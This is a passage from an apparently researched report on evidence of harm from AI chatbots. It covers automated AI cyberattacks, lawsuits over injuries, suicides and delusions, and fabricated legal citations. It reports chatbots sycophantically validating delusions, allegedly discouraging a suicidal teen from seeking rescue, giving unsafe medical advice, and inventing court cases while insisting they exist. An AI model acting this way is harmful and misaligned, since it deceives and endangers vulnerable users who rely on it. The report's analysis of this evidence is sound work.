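Suppose a criminal working by hand can try 10 targets a month and breaks into 2% of them, or one every five months. With an AI agent, he tries 500 a month at the same success rate and breaks into 10, which is 50 times as many. He has learned no new technique, and each victim could have stopped him by fixing an old security flaw.

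For a single shooting, it helps to ask whether the attacker could have found the same information elsewhere. That question isn't enough for hacking, because the attacker often could have found the information but wouldn't have had time to use it on 500 targets. Automating the work can cause a lot of extra harm even when nothing about the attack is original.

The best figures come from a November alert by the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) about ARTEX, one of these tools. The FBI reported that some attackers had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed personal information from about 67,000 people, according to JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reprints the alert. The total doesn't show how many of them later lost money. Another attack, on a backup service, led to attempted sign-ins at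 more than 2,250 of its customers' systems, which shouldn't all be counted as break-ins.

On 5 December the FBI widened its warning with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which describes ARTEX as one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks, with campaigns against governments, police and other critical sectors since at least October. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that the FBI uses "super intelligence" to mean ordinary AI, rather than a machine cleverer than people, because an executive order requires the term. The FBI named no government victims and announced no arrests, so its warning has not been tested in court as the Pirkkala case has.

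Investigators identify AI agents partly by their behaviour, such as making decisions very quickly and immediately revising requests that fail. The NCSC considers the current tools noisy and easy to detect, but investigators could miss a quieter tool or mistake a fast conventional program for an AI agent. This makes it hard to measure precisely how much of the rise is due to AI.

On 3 November the NCSC's chief, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents, though officials acknowledged that experts hadn't yet seen exploitation increase to match the surge in newly discovered software faults. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) also quotes Horne as saying that AI helps developers find and fix faults faster. The Linux project, which maintains widely used free software, had fixed more than a thousand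 faults in a month. By December the NCSC had used stronger language in a post called *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

David Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough. The evidence of more attacks already supports part of this forecast.

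### Biological and chemical attacks

As of early December 2026, no government or AI company had publicly traced a mass-casualty biological or chemical attack to a language model, although these weapons dominate AI companies' safety policies. None of the ten groups in Atherton's August 2026 summary covers such attacks. The FBI's December warning is about computer systems. The Palm Springs bomb used a chemical, but it was an explosive rather than a chemical weapon, which injures people by poisoning.

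This is reassuring about the past few years but is weak evidence about the next few. Such attacks were very rare before chatbots existed, so even if a model doubled the risk, several years could easily pass without one. Attackers also need materials, equipment and practical skill, which a chatbot can't give them directly. Researchers can use controlled trials to test whether a model improves that skill, without waiting for an attack.

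## Injuries and deaths in lawsuits and medical case reports

Some people have come to serious harm after following a chatbot's bad advice, sharing a delusion with it or talking to it about suicide. Most of the evidence comes from medical case reports and lawsuits. A case report, a doctor's published account of a single patient, can establish the injury and its likely physical cause because doctors examined the patient and ran tests, but they often have only the patient's word for what the chatbot wrote. A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, tends to be better evidence of what the chatbot wrote than of what caused the injury. Many complaints quote the chat logs at length, but they give only one side's claims, and lawyers pick the passages that help their case.

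Lawsuits and medical case reports can't show how often language models cause injuries or deaths, because doctors publish the cases that surprise them and lawyers take the cases they think they can win.

### Bromide instead of table salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. In hospital he began to hallucinate and tried to escape, so the doctors held him for psychiatric treatment. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre; the normal maximum is about 7. He went home after three weeks.

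The blood test confirmed that bromide made him ill. The evidence for the chatbot's role is weaker because the doctors never saw his conversation. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide, with no specific health warning. That makes his account plausible, but his own chatbot may have been discussing cleaning products, where the substitution makes sense.

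The man was certainly injured, and the model probably produced the output in question. The evidence for the fourth level of proof, that the model made the difference, is unusually strong for a single patient. Very few people use bromide to season food, so he probably didn't come up with the idea by coincidence, though he might have found it on a website.

*Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger et al., 2024) describes a man who consulted the chatbot about disturbed vision after a heart procedure and put off getting help. He had suffered a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain, which can precede a stroke. It is harder to prove that a chatbot caused a delay like this than a poisoning, because no test can show when he would have gone to hospital without it.

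### Psychosis in the clinic

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, usually through hallucinations or delusions (fixed false beliefs). *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. Unlike the doctors in the bromide case, Pierre and colleagues could read the patient's chat logs, so both the chatbot's output and her illness are well documented. The logs showed the chatbot validating and encouraging her belief.

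The cause of the woman's psychosis is unclear. She was short of sleep and taking prescribed stimulants, and either can contribute to psychosis. When doctors suspect that a drug causes a rash, they check whether the rash clears when the patient stops the drug and returns when the patient restarts it. The woman's delusions cleared in hospital and returned three months later, but by then she had stopped her antipsychotic medicine, restarted the stimulants and continued using chatbots heavily. Any of these could explain the relapse.

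Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026), in *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness*, searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. That is about 7 in 10,000, a poor estimate of the true share because doctors write about chatbots only if the subject comes up. Everyone studied was already a psychiatric patient, so the study can't show whether chatbots make healthy people ill.

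### Lawsuits over medical advice

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026. His health problems began in 2022, and he felt that doctors dismissed them. Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing him, alleges in the complaint *Winters v. OpenAI* (2026) that ChatGPT advised him to consult a healthcare provider when he asked about a numb thigh in October 2024. From February 2025, according to the complaint, it offered him treatment plans, with fewer and fewer reminders to see a doctor.

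Winters alleges that ChatGPT diagnosed him with a nervous system disorder and encouraged him to rest in a recliner. It allegedly told him that his dizzy spells would be serious only after at least 8 to 10 more. In July 2025 he mentioned tenderness in his groin, and the chatbot replied that it was probably "not something dangerous". Hours later, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him. According to the lawsuit, the chatbot then urged him to skip the rehabilitation his doctors recommended (Reuters, *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment*, 2026).

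The quoted messages, if accurate, show what ChatGPT wrote, and hospital records can confirm the injury. Whether ChatGPT changed the outcome involves two separate claims. The first is that sitting still caused the clots, which Winters says his doctors thought likely. The second is that false reassurance kept him from getting treatment in time. His family was urging him to seek care, which makes it more plausible that he would have done so if the chatbot hadn't reassured him. But he had lost patience with doctors before he used it, so he might have stayed at home anyway.

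The complaint also shows why lawyers' claims need checking. It says, citing OpenAI, that hundreds of millions of people consult ChatGPT about health every day, but Reuters gives the company's figure as 40 million.

In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old Amazon engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death that February. According to *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (Colliander, 2026), they allege that ChatGPT helped her reduce her seizure medicine to nothing and hide this from her doctors. The central allegation, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, is that the chatbot designed the reduction schedule.

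The family's law firm says the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which also kills people who take their medicine. The American Academy of Neurology puts the risk at about 1 in 1,000 adults with epilepsy a year, and frequent severe seizures raise it considerably. If the parents can show that she stopped the drug on ChatGPT's schedule, they will have a strong case that this contributed to her death, but they can't rule out that she would have died anyway. The alleged secrecy matters because a doctor who knew about the plan could have stopped it.

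The parents of Sam Nelson, who died of an accidental overdose in 2025, sued OpenAI in May 2026. According to Gizmodo, a toxicology report found that a mixture of alcohol, Xanax and kratom (a plant-based drug) had probably stopped his breathing. His parents say ChatGPT warned him about some drug combinations, but they allege that it also recommended doses and never told him to get urgent help. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reports that OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said the version of ChatGPT he used was no longer available.

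A fourth plaintiff, David Rosenthal, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose psychiatric medicines and doses and reassured him when he disregarded his doctor. He was hospitalized for mental health problems soon after he began consulting it, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. The timing fits his account, but he may have turned to ChatGPT because he was already getting worse.

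None of these four people is said to have wanted to hurt anyone, so all four cases count as overreliance. In each case, the injury or death is much better established than the chatbot's role in it.

### Lawsuits over suicide

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that one of the company's chatbots, which play invented characters, had pushed him to kill himself. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. According to their complaint, Edelson's *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), he began by asking ChatGPT about geometry and chemistry and within months was confiding in it about suicide.

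The Raines make three accusations, which need different evidence. One is that ChatGPT gave their son technical information about methods, and they allege that this included an assessment of his preparations on the night he died. A search engine doesn't assess a person's preparations, though OpenAI could answer that some of the other information was already public.

They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged him by validating his plans and offering to draft a farewell note. The complaint quotes him as writing that he wanted to leave something in his room for his family to find, so that somebody would stop him, and ChatGPT as asking him not to. This is the most important allegation in the case, because a different reply at that moment could have brought in someone able to help.

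The third accusation is that ChatGPT failed to get him to outside help. The family concedes that the chatbot sometimes mentioned crisis services, but calls these mentions perfunctory. In its November 2025 response to the suit, OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. These accounts can both be true, since he and ChatGPT exchanged thousands of messages and a hotline number does little good if the next reply goes back to discussing the plan.

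The family's lawyers also counted 1,275 mentions of suicide in ChatGPT's messages, about six times as many as in the son's. A message that urges someone to call a suicide hotline also mentions suicide, so a useful count would separate those messages from the rest.

CNN reviewed Zane Shamblin's messages from the last night of his life and reported that ChatGPT first gave the 23-year-old a hotline number after about four and a half hours. His parents sued in November 2025, blaming the chatbot for his mental illness and suicide, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). The messages are strong evidence that the referral came late, but they can't show whether he would have called if ChatGPT had given him the number sooner.

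These suicides count as cases of dangerous assistance if the chatbot encouraged them or gave information for carrying them out, but not if it only failed to recommend help.

### Lawsuits over delusions

Other plaintiffs say ChatGPT drew them into false beliefs. Allan Brooks, a 48-year-old Canadian, used it for emails and work for nearly two years before its behaviour changed, according to Tech Justice Law's *Brooks v. OpenAI* (2025). The New York Times, which analysed the full conversation, reported that he spent about 300 hours over three weeks in 2025 convinced he had made a mathematical discovery. He asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, and ChatGPT kept assuring him that it was.

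The Brooks case is good evidence for both the first and second levels, because a newspaper read the whole transcript and Brooks acted on his belief by contacting experts and officials. It also suggests that telling users to check a chatbot's claims may not be enough, since Brooks checked repeatedly but did so by asking the same chatbot.

Christian Faith Madison, a 29-year-old from Alabama, started using ChatGPT in December 2024 for emails and expenses and died by suicide in June 2025. Her family alleges that it fed her religious delusions and told her she was prophetic, not delusional. Dupré (2026), in *Lawsuit Alleges That ChatGPT Encouraged Suicide of Woman Who Walked Into Traffic*, says the case is one of more than two dozen concerning psychological harm, death or other damage after long interactions with ChatGPT. If the family is right, her delusion began as overreliance, but her death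 counts as dangerous assistance because ChatGPT encouraged her suicide.

The suits have kept coming. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

### State lawsuits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. The eight states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

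*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the eight states share the same lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical. The suits are therefore better treated as one set of allegations than as eight separate investigations. They could also succeed without settling the question of injury, since a state can often prove that a company misled consumers without proving that the product killed anyone.

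Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026 and made more of its evidence public that October. The state alleges that in 2025 one chatbot insulted a user who was worried about their weight and recommended starvation, and that another encouraged a user who was thinking about self-harm. The evidence includes an email that a user sent the company in March 2025 about abusive replies. An email written before the lawsuit is stronger evidence than a recollection produced for it, but it still only reaches the first level of proof. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) notes that the circumstances are unclear and that the complaint doesn't give the users' ages, except to state that some were children.

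Oberoi tried to get similar replies from Character.AI and couldn't. The company had by then restricted open-ended chats for minors and added tools for users in crisis, so the product may have improved. The test is therefore little evidence of what Character.AI wrote in 2025.

### What the courts have decided

As of early December 2026, no court is known to have found that a chatbot caused a user's suicide or psychosis. The rulings so far concern whether and where the cases can go ahead.

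In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed and rejected, at that stage, the argument that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred them. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* mentions the decision in its report on the Raine suit. At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true and decides only whether the law would give her a remedy, so the ruling is not evidence of what happened to Garcia's son.

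Garcia agreed in January 2026 to settle with Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the defendants also settled four other cases. Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reports that the court documents didn't disclose the terms. Without the terms, it is hard to tell whether the defendants settled because they expected to lose or because they didn't want a jury to hear from a grieving mother.

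The suits against OpenAI have moved more slowly. On 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered 13 of them to proceed together, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists 12. Of the eight cases in the original request to coordinate them, five concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

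In April a federal judge refused to pause a separate case about a man who killed his mother and himself. The judge thought the state proceedings wouldn't resolve every claim, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a California judge also ordered OpenAI that month to keep an alleged stalker's account blocked for about three weeks, until a fuller hearing. The emergency order shows that the judge took the danger seriously, but it leaves the facts to be decided later. The families in San Francisco are still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

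### Why long conversations might be dangerous

Plaintiffs in most of the suits against OpenAI give a similar explanation. A user starts by asking the chatbot for help with homework or emails and gradually confides in it more. The chatbot's training has made it too agreeable, and its memory feature brings what the user confided into later conversations. Its safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer, and the user spends less time with people who would disagree.

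On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post acknowledging that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". A plausible technical reason is that each reply depends on the conversation so far, so hundreds of warm, agreeable replies make another one more likely. Winters describes medical reminders becoming less frequent, which would fit this explanation. Someone with his full logs could test this by counting the reminders month by month.

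Long conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards never deteriorated, just as generating more completions per prompt raises the chance of a toxic one in laboratory tests. If 1 reply in 1,000 is dangerous, the chance of at least one dangerous reply is 1% in ten replies and 95% in 3,000. A dangerous reply near the end of a very long log is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards had deteriorated. Much better evidence would be a rise in the share of dangerous replies as the conversation went on.

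Flattery does not fully explain these cases. Many of the suits involve GPT-4o, but its notoriously sycophantic update came out on 25 April 2025, two weeks after Adam Raine died. Winters was already getting treatment plans in February. The plaintiffs therefore have to show that GPT-4o was dangerously agreeable before that update, as the Raines allege.

Reverse causation is a bigger problem. Someone who is becoming manic may sleep little and type all night, and someone who is severely depressed may withdraw from friends and talk to a chatbot instead. Either would produce long chat logs shortly before a crisis even if the chatbot had no effect.

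### The companies' defences and prior illness

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT isn't a doctor and that people shouldn't use it as one. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Reuters that treating chatbots as "the whole story" behind people's medical decisions oversimplifies a bigger problem. Other causes do matter, but a plaintiff has to show only that the injury wouldn't have happened without the chatbot, not that the chatbot was the sole cause. The warning not to rely on ChatGPT for medical care is also less persuasive if ChatGPT offers to write treatment plans.

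In the Raine case, OpenAI also blamed misuse, citing terms that require minors to have a parent's permission and forbid users to get around its safeguards. This defence seems too convenient for a product that teenagers use for homework. The family alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm, and if so, the company had plenty of warning.

OpenAI's better argument is that Raine had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. Setzer had also been struggling with his mental health. In another suit, a Californian with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.

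A user's prior illness makes it harder to show that the chatbot caused the injury or death, because the person was already at risk. But it also makes it easier to argue that the company should have taken more care, because any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are ill. American courts generally don't excuse a careless defendant just because the victim was fragile. However, they have traditionally been more reluctant to hold anyone else responsible for a suicide, though there are exceptions.

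Epidemiologists have a simple formula for the difficulty of proving cause in a single case:

probability that the exposure made the difference = (risk with it − risk without it) ÷ risk with it

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 severely depressed people, 3 would die by suicide in a year without chatbots and 4 would die with them. The probability that any given death wouldn't have happened without a chatbot is then (4 − 3) ÷ 4, or 25%. A civil court usually requires more than 50%, so all four families could lose even though a chatbot made the difference in one of the deaths. A family whose only evidence was the average risk could win only if chatbots more than doubled that risk, and nobody has measured whether they do.

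Chat logs can give a better estimate for an individual case than the 25% average. If a log shows that someone was hoping for rescue and the chatbot talked him out of seeking it, the probability in his case is higher. If it shows that he had settled on a plan before he opened the app, the probability is lower. The full logs are therefore much more useful than the quotations in a complaint.

### People whom chatbots helped

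Court records can't show the net effect of chatbots on suicide, because suicides that a chatbot prevented don't lead to lawsuits. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, and 30 of them (3%) credited it with halting their suicidal thoughts.

The thirty students' reports can't be compared directly with the smaller number of deaths in the suits described here. The students reported what they believed had helped them, and suicidal thoughts often pass without leading to an attempt. Students whom Replika had harmed may also have stopped using it, or died, before the survey. The lawsuits include only deaths that a family connected to a chatbot and took to a lawyer.

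Chatbots have helped in other ways too. The Danish researchers found patients who used them to understand their illness or for company. Brooks began to escape his delusion when a rival chatbot, Google's Gemini, told him his discovery was almost certainly not real. In 2023 the American programme Today reported on a boy in chronic pain who had seen 17 doctors in three years. His mother entered his scan results into ChatGPT, which suggested a spinal condition that a neurosurgeon then confirmed. This case is about as well documented as the cases of bad advice, and like them it doesn't show how often such things happen.

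About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. At that rate, a study comparing chatbot users with similar people who don't use chatbots would need to follow roughly 3 million of each for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a suicide rate about 20% higher among users. OpenAI has more than enough users for the first group, but it usually can't tell which of them have died.

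## False citations and errors in formal records

Courts provide unusually good evidence of overreliance. Opponents check each other's filings, and the judge can order whoever signed a filing to explain its source. A lawyer who files an invented precedent (an earlier ruling that judges are supposed to follow) has also clearly been influenced by the false output, which is hard to establish in the lawsuits over suicide and delusion.

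### How invented cases reached a judge

Many American lawyers first heard of the problem through a lawsuit against the airline Avianca. Roberto Mata said that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss his claim because he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, an aviation treaty with a two-year limit. The judge's ruling on what his lawyers did next, Castel (2023), in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, reconstructs almost every step:

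1. Steven Schwartz, who was handling the case, had little access to federal rulings through his firm's research service. He turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a "super search engine".
2. He told it to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year limit, and then to "provide case law" and "show me more cases". ChatGPT invented them. One, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, came with a docket number, three named judges and references to other cases that didn't exist.
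3. Schwartz wrote a brief from these excerpts without seeing a single full opinion. His colleague Peter LoDuca read it for style, signed it and filed it on 1 March 2023.
4. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers replied that they couldn't find most of the cases. The judge couldn't find several of them either, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies.
5. On 25 April the lawyers handed in excerpts of the fake opinions.
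6. A month later Schwartz admitted that ChatGPT had made them up. In June Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them and made them write to the judges whose names appeared on the fakes.

Schwartz looked for *Varghese* and, when he couldn't find it, assumed that it was unpublished or hard to get. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it replied that the case "does indeed exist". Like Allan Brooks, he was checking a chatbot's claim with the same chatbot. Reading the excerpt carefully would have worked better, because it starts with a claim over one man's death and turns into a complaint by another man who couldn't board an overbooked flight.

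The case began as overreliance, but Judge Castel fined the lawyers for "acts of conscious avoidance" and for misleading him. He wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's reply.

Such filings continued after three years of publicity. In March 2026 a federal appeals court dealt with three appeals over a fireworks show in Athens, Tennessee. *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn* (Bush, 2026) lists more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact in the briefs. A footnote in the city's brief prompted the court to investigate. It ordered the two lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, to provide copies of every case cited and to say whether they had used AI. They replied that the order was void because a clerk had signed it.

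Bush fined them $15,000 each, saying smaller fines had "plainly been inadequate". He also ordered them to pay the city's legal fees for all three appeals and double its other costs. The law firm Dinsmore & Shohl, in *6th Circuit Court Of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions For Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* (2026), puts the total above $100,000. These two were hardly typical, because another court had already suspended Irion for five years for lying to it, and most people caught with fake cases apologise.

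### The Charlotin database

The best-known count comes from Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris who began collecting court decisions involving hallucinations in legal filings in April 2025. His total was 149 in June 2025 and 1,455 in May 2026. It had reached 2,334 by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, with exceptions for some in which AI use was only alleged. Its 2,334 entries include warnings as well as fines, so the total is not a count of punished lawyers. The entries also show that Mata's lawyers weren't the first. In April 2023 Brazil's electoral court fined a lawyer 2,604 reais over a filing that came with a fable co-written with ChatGPT.

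The legal data company Vaquill AI downloaded the database in October 2026, when it held 2,184 decisions from dozens of countries, including 1,492 (68%) from the United States. Charlotin finds American court records easier to get, so the high share doesn't show that Americans are more careless. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American entries and lawyers for 587.

Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, breaks down the American decisions by year. There were 11 in 2023 and 37 in 2024, and then the numbers took off:

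| US decisions | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| All | 524 | 668 |
| Self-represented people | 308 (59%) | 405 (61%) |
| Lawyers | 208 (40%) | 256 (38%) |
| With a fine or other payment | 97 (19%) | 58 (9%) |
| With a referral for discipline | 59 (11%) | 21 (3%) |

In Langham's figures, the share of decisions with a financial penalty halved, even though the mix of lawyers and self-represented people hardly changed. This seems to conflict with her conclusion that judges have run out of patience. Some of the 2026 entries may be orders to explain, with the penalty still to come. Judges may also now treat fake citations as a routine nuisance.

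Penalties are usually modest. Among American entries that involve a lawyer and a sum of money, Vaquill AI found a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000. Courts can also suspend lawyers. In June 2026 a federal appeals court barred lawyers from practising before it for six months, and wrote that it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their AI use and apologised when they first corrected the brief.

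### Why the numbers rose

News stories often repeat that American cases involving false citations rose sevenfold in 2025. The figure comes from Bloomberg Law's *More AI-Using Litigants Getting Caught Hallucinating* (2025), which analysed court opinions and orders up to October of that year. Charlotin's American count rose fourteenfold over the whole year. Both counts cover only people whom judges caught and wrote about, so they could rise because more people file false citations or because judges have become better at spotting them.

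eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) doubts that better detection is the explanation. If it were, the argument goes, people would also have found a lot of cases from 2023 and 2024. This is a good reply to the idea that researchers have merely become better at searching old judgments. It doesn't work against the idea that judges have become more suspicious, because a judge who learned to check citations in 2025 has no reason to reopen a brief from 2023. A fake that nobody noticed then left nothing in the judgment for Charlotin to find.

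More people are using AI to write court documents. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a study of county court complaints in which signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third of the complaints examined in Santa Clara County, California, in 2026. The exact share is uncertain, since one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings. The researchers adjusted their method using known hallucination cases and complaints written before ChatGPT. With growth on that scale, the number of fake citations found would have risen even if nobody had become better at catching them.

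The count now seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a decline he attributes mainly to better models. But the recent counts may be low because some decisions are added to the database late. His total for 2026, including 117 cases from the unfinished fourth quarter, is 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from earlier years. In mid-December 2025 the database held only 690. Few of the roughly 250 earlier decisions added since then can date from the last two weeks of December, so most were added late. If decisions are being added just as late this year, the third-quarter count could end up as high as the first.

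Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* finds that free and cheap models are probably not inventing fewer citations in legal work. People who can't afford a lawyer are most likely to use these models. A 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found that even specialised legal research tools with access to real documents hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

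### The British cases

The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a similar list for the United Kingdom. He knew of two or three cases in February 2025. His list had 76 entries at the start of September (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, Lee, 2026) and 100 eight weeks later. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), 64% of the entries concern people without a lawyer, 18% concern lawyers, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Employment tribunals account for the largest share, 24%.

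Lee includes suspected and disputed cases, and warns that an entry doesn't prove anyone used AI. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's narrower search of judgments found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026). The count includes problems other than false citations. In one case, a police officer had Microsoft's Copilot write a victim's statement that would make a judge "weep when reading".

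In April 2026 a senior lawyer at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the British state prosecutor, decided to continue prosecuting a boy, now 14, over something he allegedly did at 11. In her written reasons, she relied three times on a ruling called *R v J*, which doesn't exist. The boy's lawyers discovered this when the CPS disclosed the document in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026). The prosecutor said she had meant a real decision from 15 years earlier, according to the Ukrainian legal weekly Закон і Бізнес's *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026). Two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error hadn't changed the outcome.

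Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, reports that this was the second time the CPS had put fictitious cases before the court. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports that in the earlier incident, the opposing side and the court both missed two fake authorities at the first stage of an appeal. Court evidence is good because opponents and judges scrutinise it, but they sometimes miss errors.

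### Did AI write it?

Court records often prove that someone relied on a fake citation without proving that a language model wrote it. The CPS judgment doesn't establish where *R v J* came from, though the Guardian understands that it was an AI answer to an internet search. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that Bush made no finding of AI use either. He didn't need one, because lawyers must read every case they cite, whatever its source. Among the 587 American entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's database, 466 list the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified".

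A Nebraska murder appeal shows that a case can be counted as an AI incident without proof that AI was involved. On 4 December 2026, in *State v. Smith*, the state's supreme court found two fictitious cases in a brief. The lawyer admitted that she hadn't checked enough and couldn't explain them, but she denied that AI had written that part. The court referred her for possible discipline and didn't determine where the fictitious cases came from. *The Cat Anomaly #22* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that a tracker run by Axis Intelligence listed the case as an AI failure, although the tracker's own rules exclude judgments that don't establish the source of a false citation.

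AI is still the most likely source of most of these citations. Two dozen plausible fakes would be hard to produce by accident, and people who misremember a case don't usually invent quotations for it. Two wrong citations are easier to explain in other ways, so when there are fewer errors, attributing them to AI depends more on someone admitting they used it.

### Who was harmed

Clients are the obvious victims of fake citations, but it's often unclear what they lost. Castel warned that fake cases can deprive clients of arguments based on real ones, and he dismissed Mata's claim, as Above the Law reports. But Avianca's lawyers argued that Mata had cited no real authority for pausing the deadline. Bush quotes a California court as saying that hallucinations are more likely when little real law supports the lawyer's request. Weak arguments are therefore more likely to include invented cases,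 and many of these clients would have lost anyway.

Other clients were more plausibly harmed. Bush thought that some real cases might have supported the Tennessee appeal, though the court ruled against it. He added that judges would now view the lawyers' other clients with scepticism. In Nebraska, a man appealing against a murder conviction had the arguments attached to the fake cases struck by the court because of his lawyer's carelessness.

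False citations sometimes come from the client. One of the two disputes in the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) was an £89.4 million claim against a Qatari bank. The solicitor relied on the claimant's own legal research, which included 18 fake cases, New Law Journal reported.

Opponents nearly always lose time and money, because they have to search for cases that don't exist. The city of Athens will recover its fees, but in most American decisions on the list nobody has to pay. Courts lose time too. Bush and his colleagues had to check every citation in three appeals. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that a Texas judge, faced with a brief whose only real case came from the other side, complained that her busy court had few resources for finding such errors.

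Some errors do little damage. While defending a copyright suit, Anthropic filed an expert's statement that cited a nonexistent article because Claude had garbled a reference while formatting it. MBHB's *AI Hallucination in Legal Cases Remain a Problem* explains that the real article was found, though the judge still considered the mistake serious.

The worst outcome is a ruling that relies on invented law. Langham's figures include eight American entries from 2025 and 2026 attributed to judges. Reason's *AI in Court* reports that a California appeals court upheld an order citing nonexistent cases, which one side had introduced and the other side's lawyer hadn't noticed. This is more serious than a fine because the fake cases also got past the judge and into an order that someone had to obey.

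Fake cases could also spread from one ruling to the next. When Castel attached *Varghese* to his opinion as a warning, the two main American legal databases added its full text and linked its citations, then removed it within days. By June 2026 only one other court had cited it, in a decision about another lawyer's fake cases.

### Set against all filings

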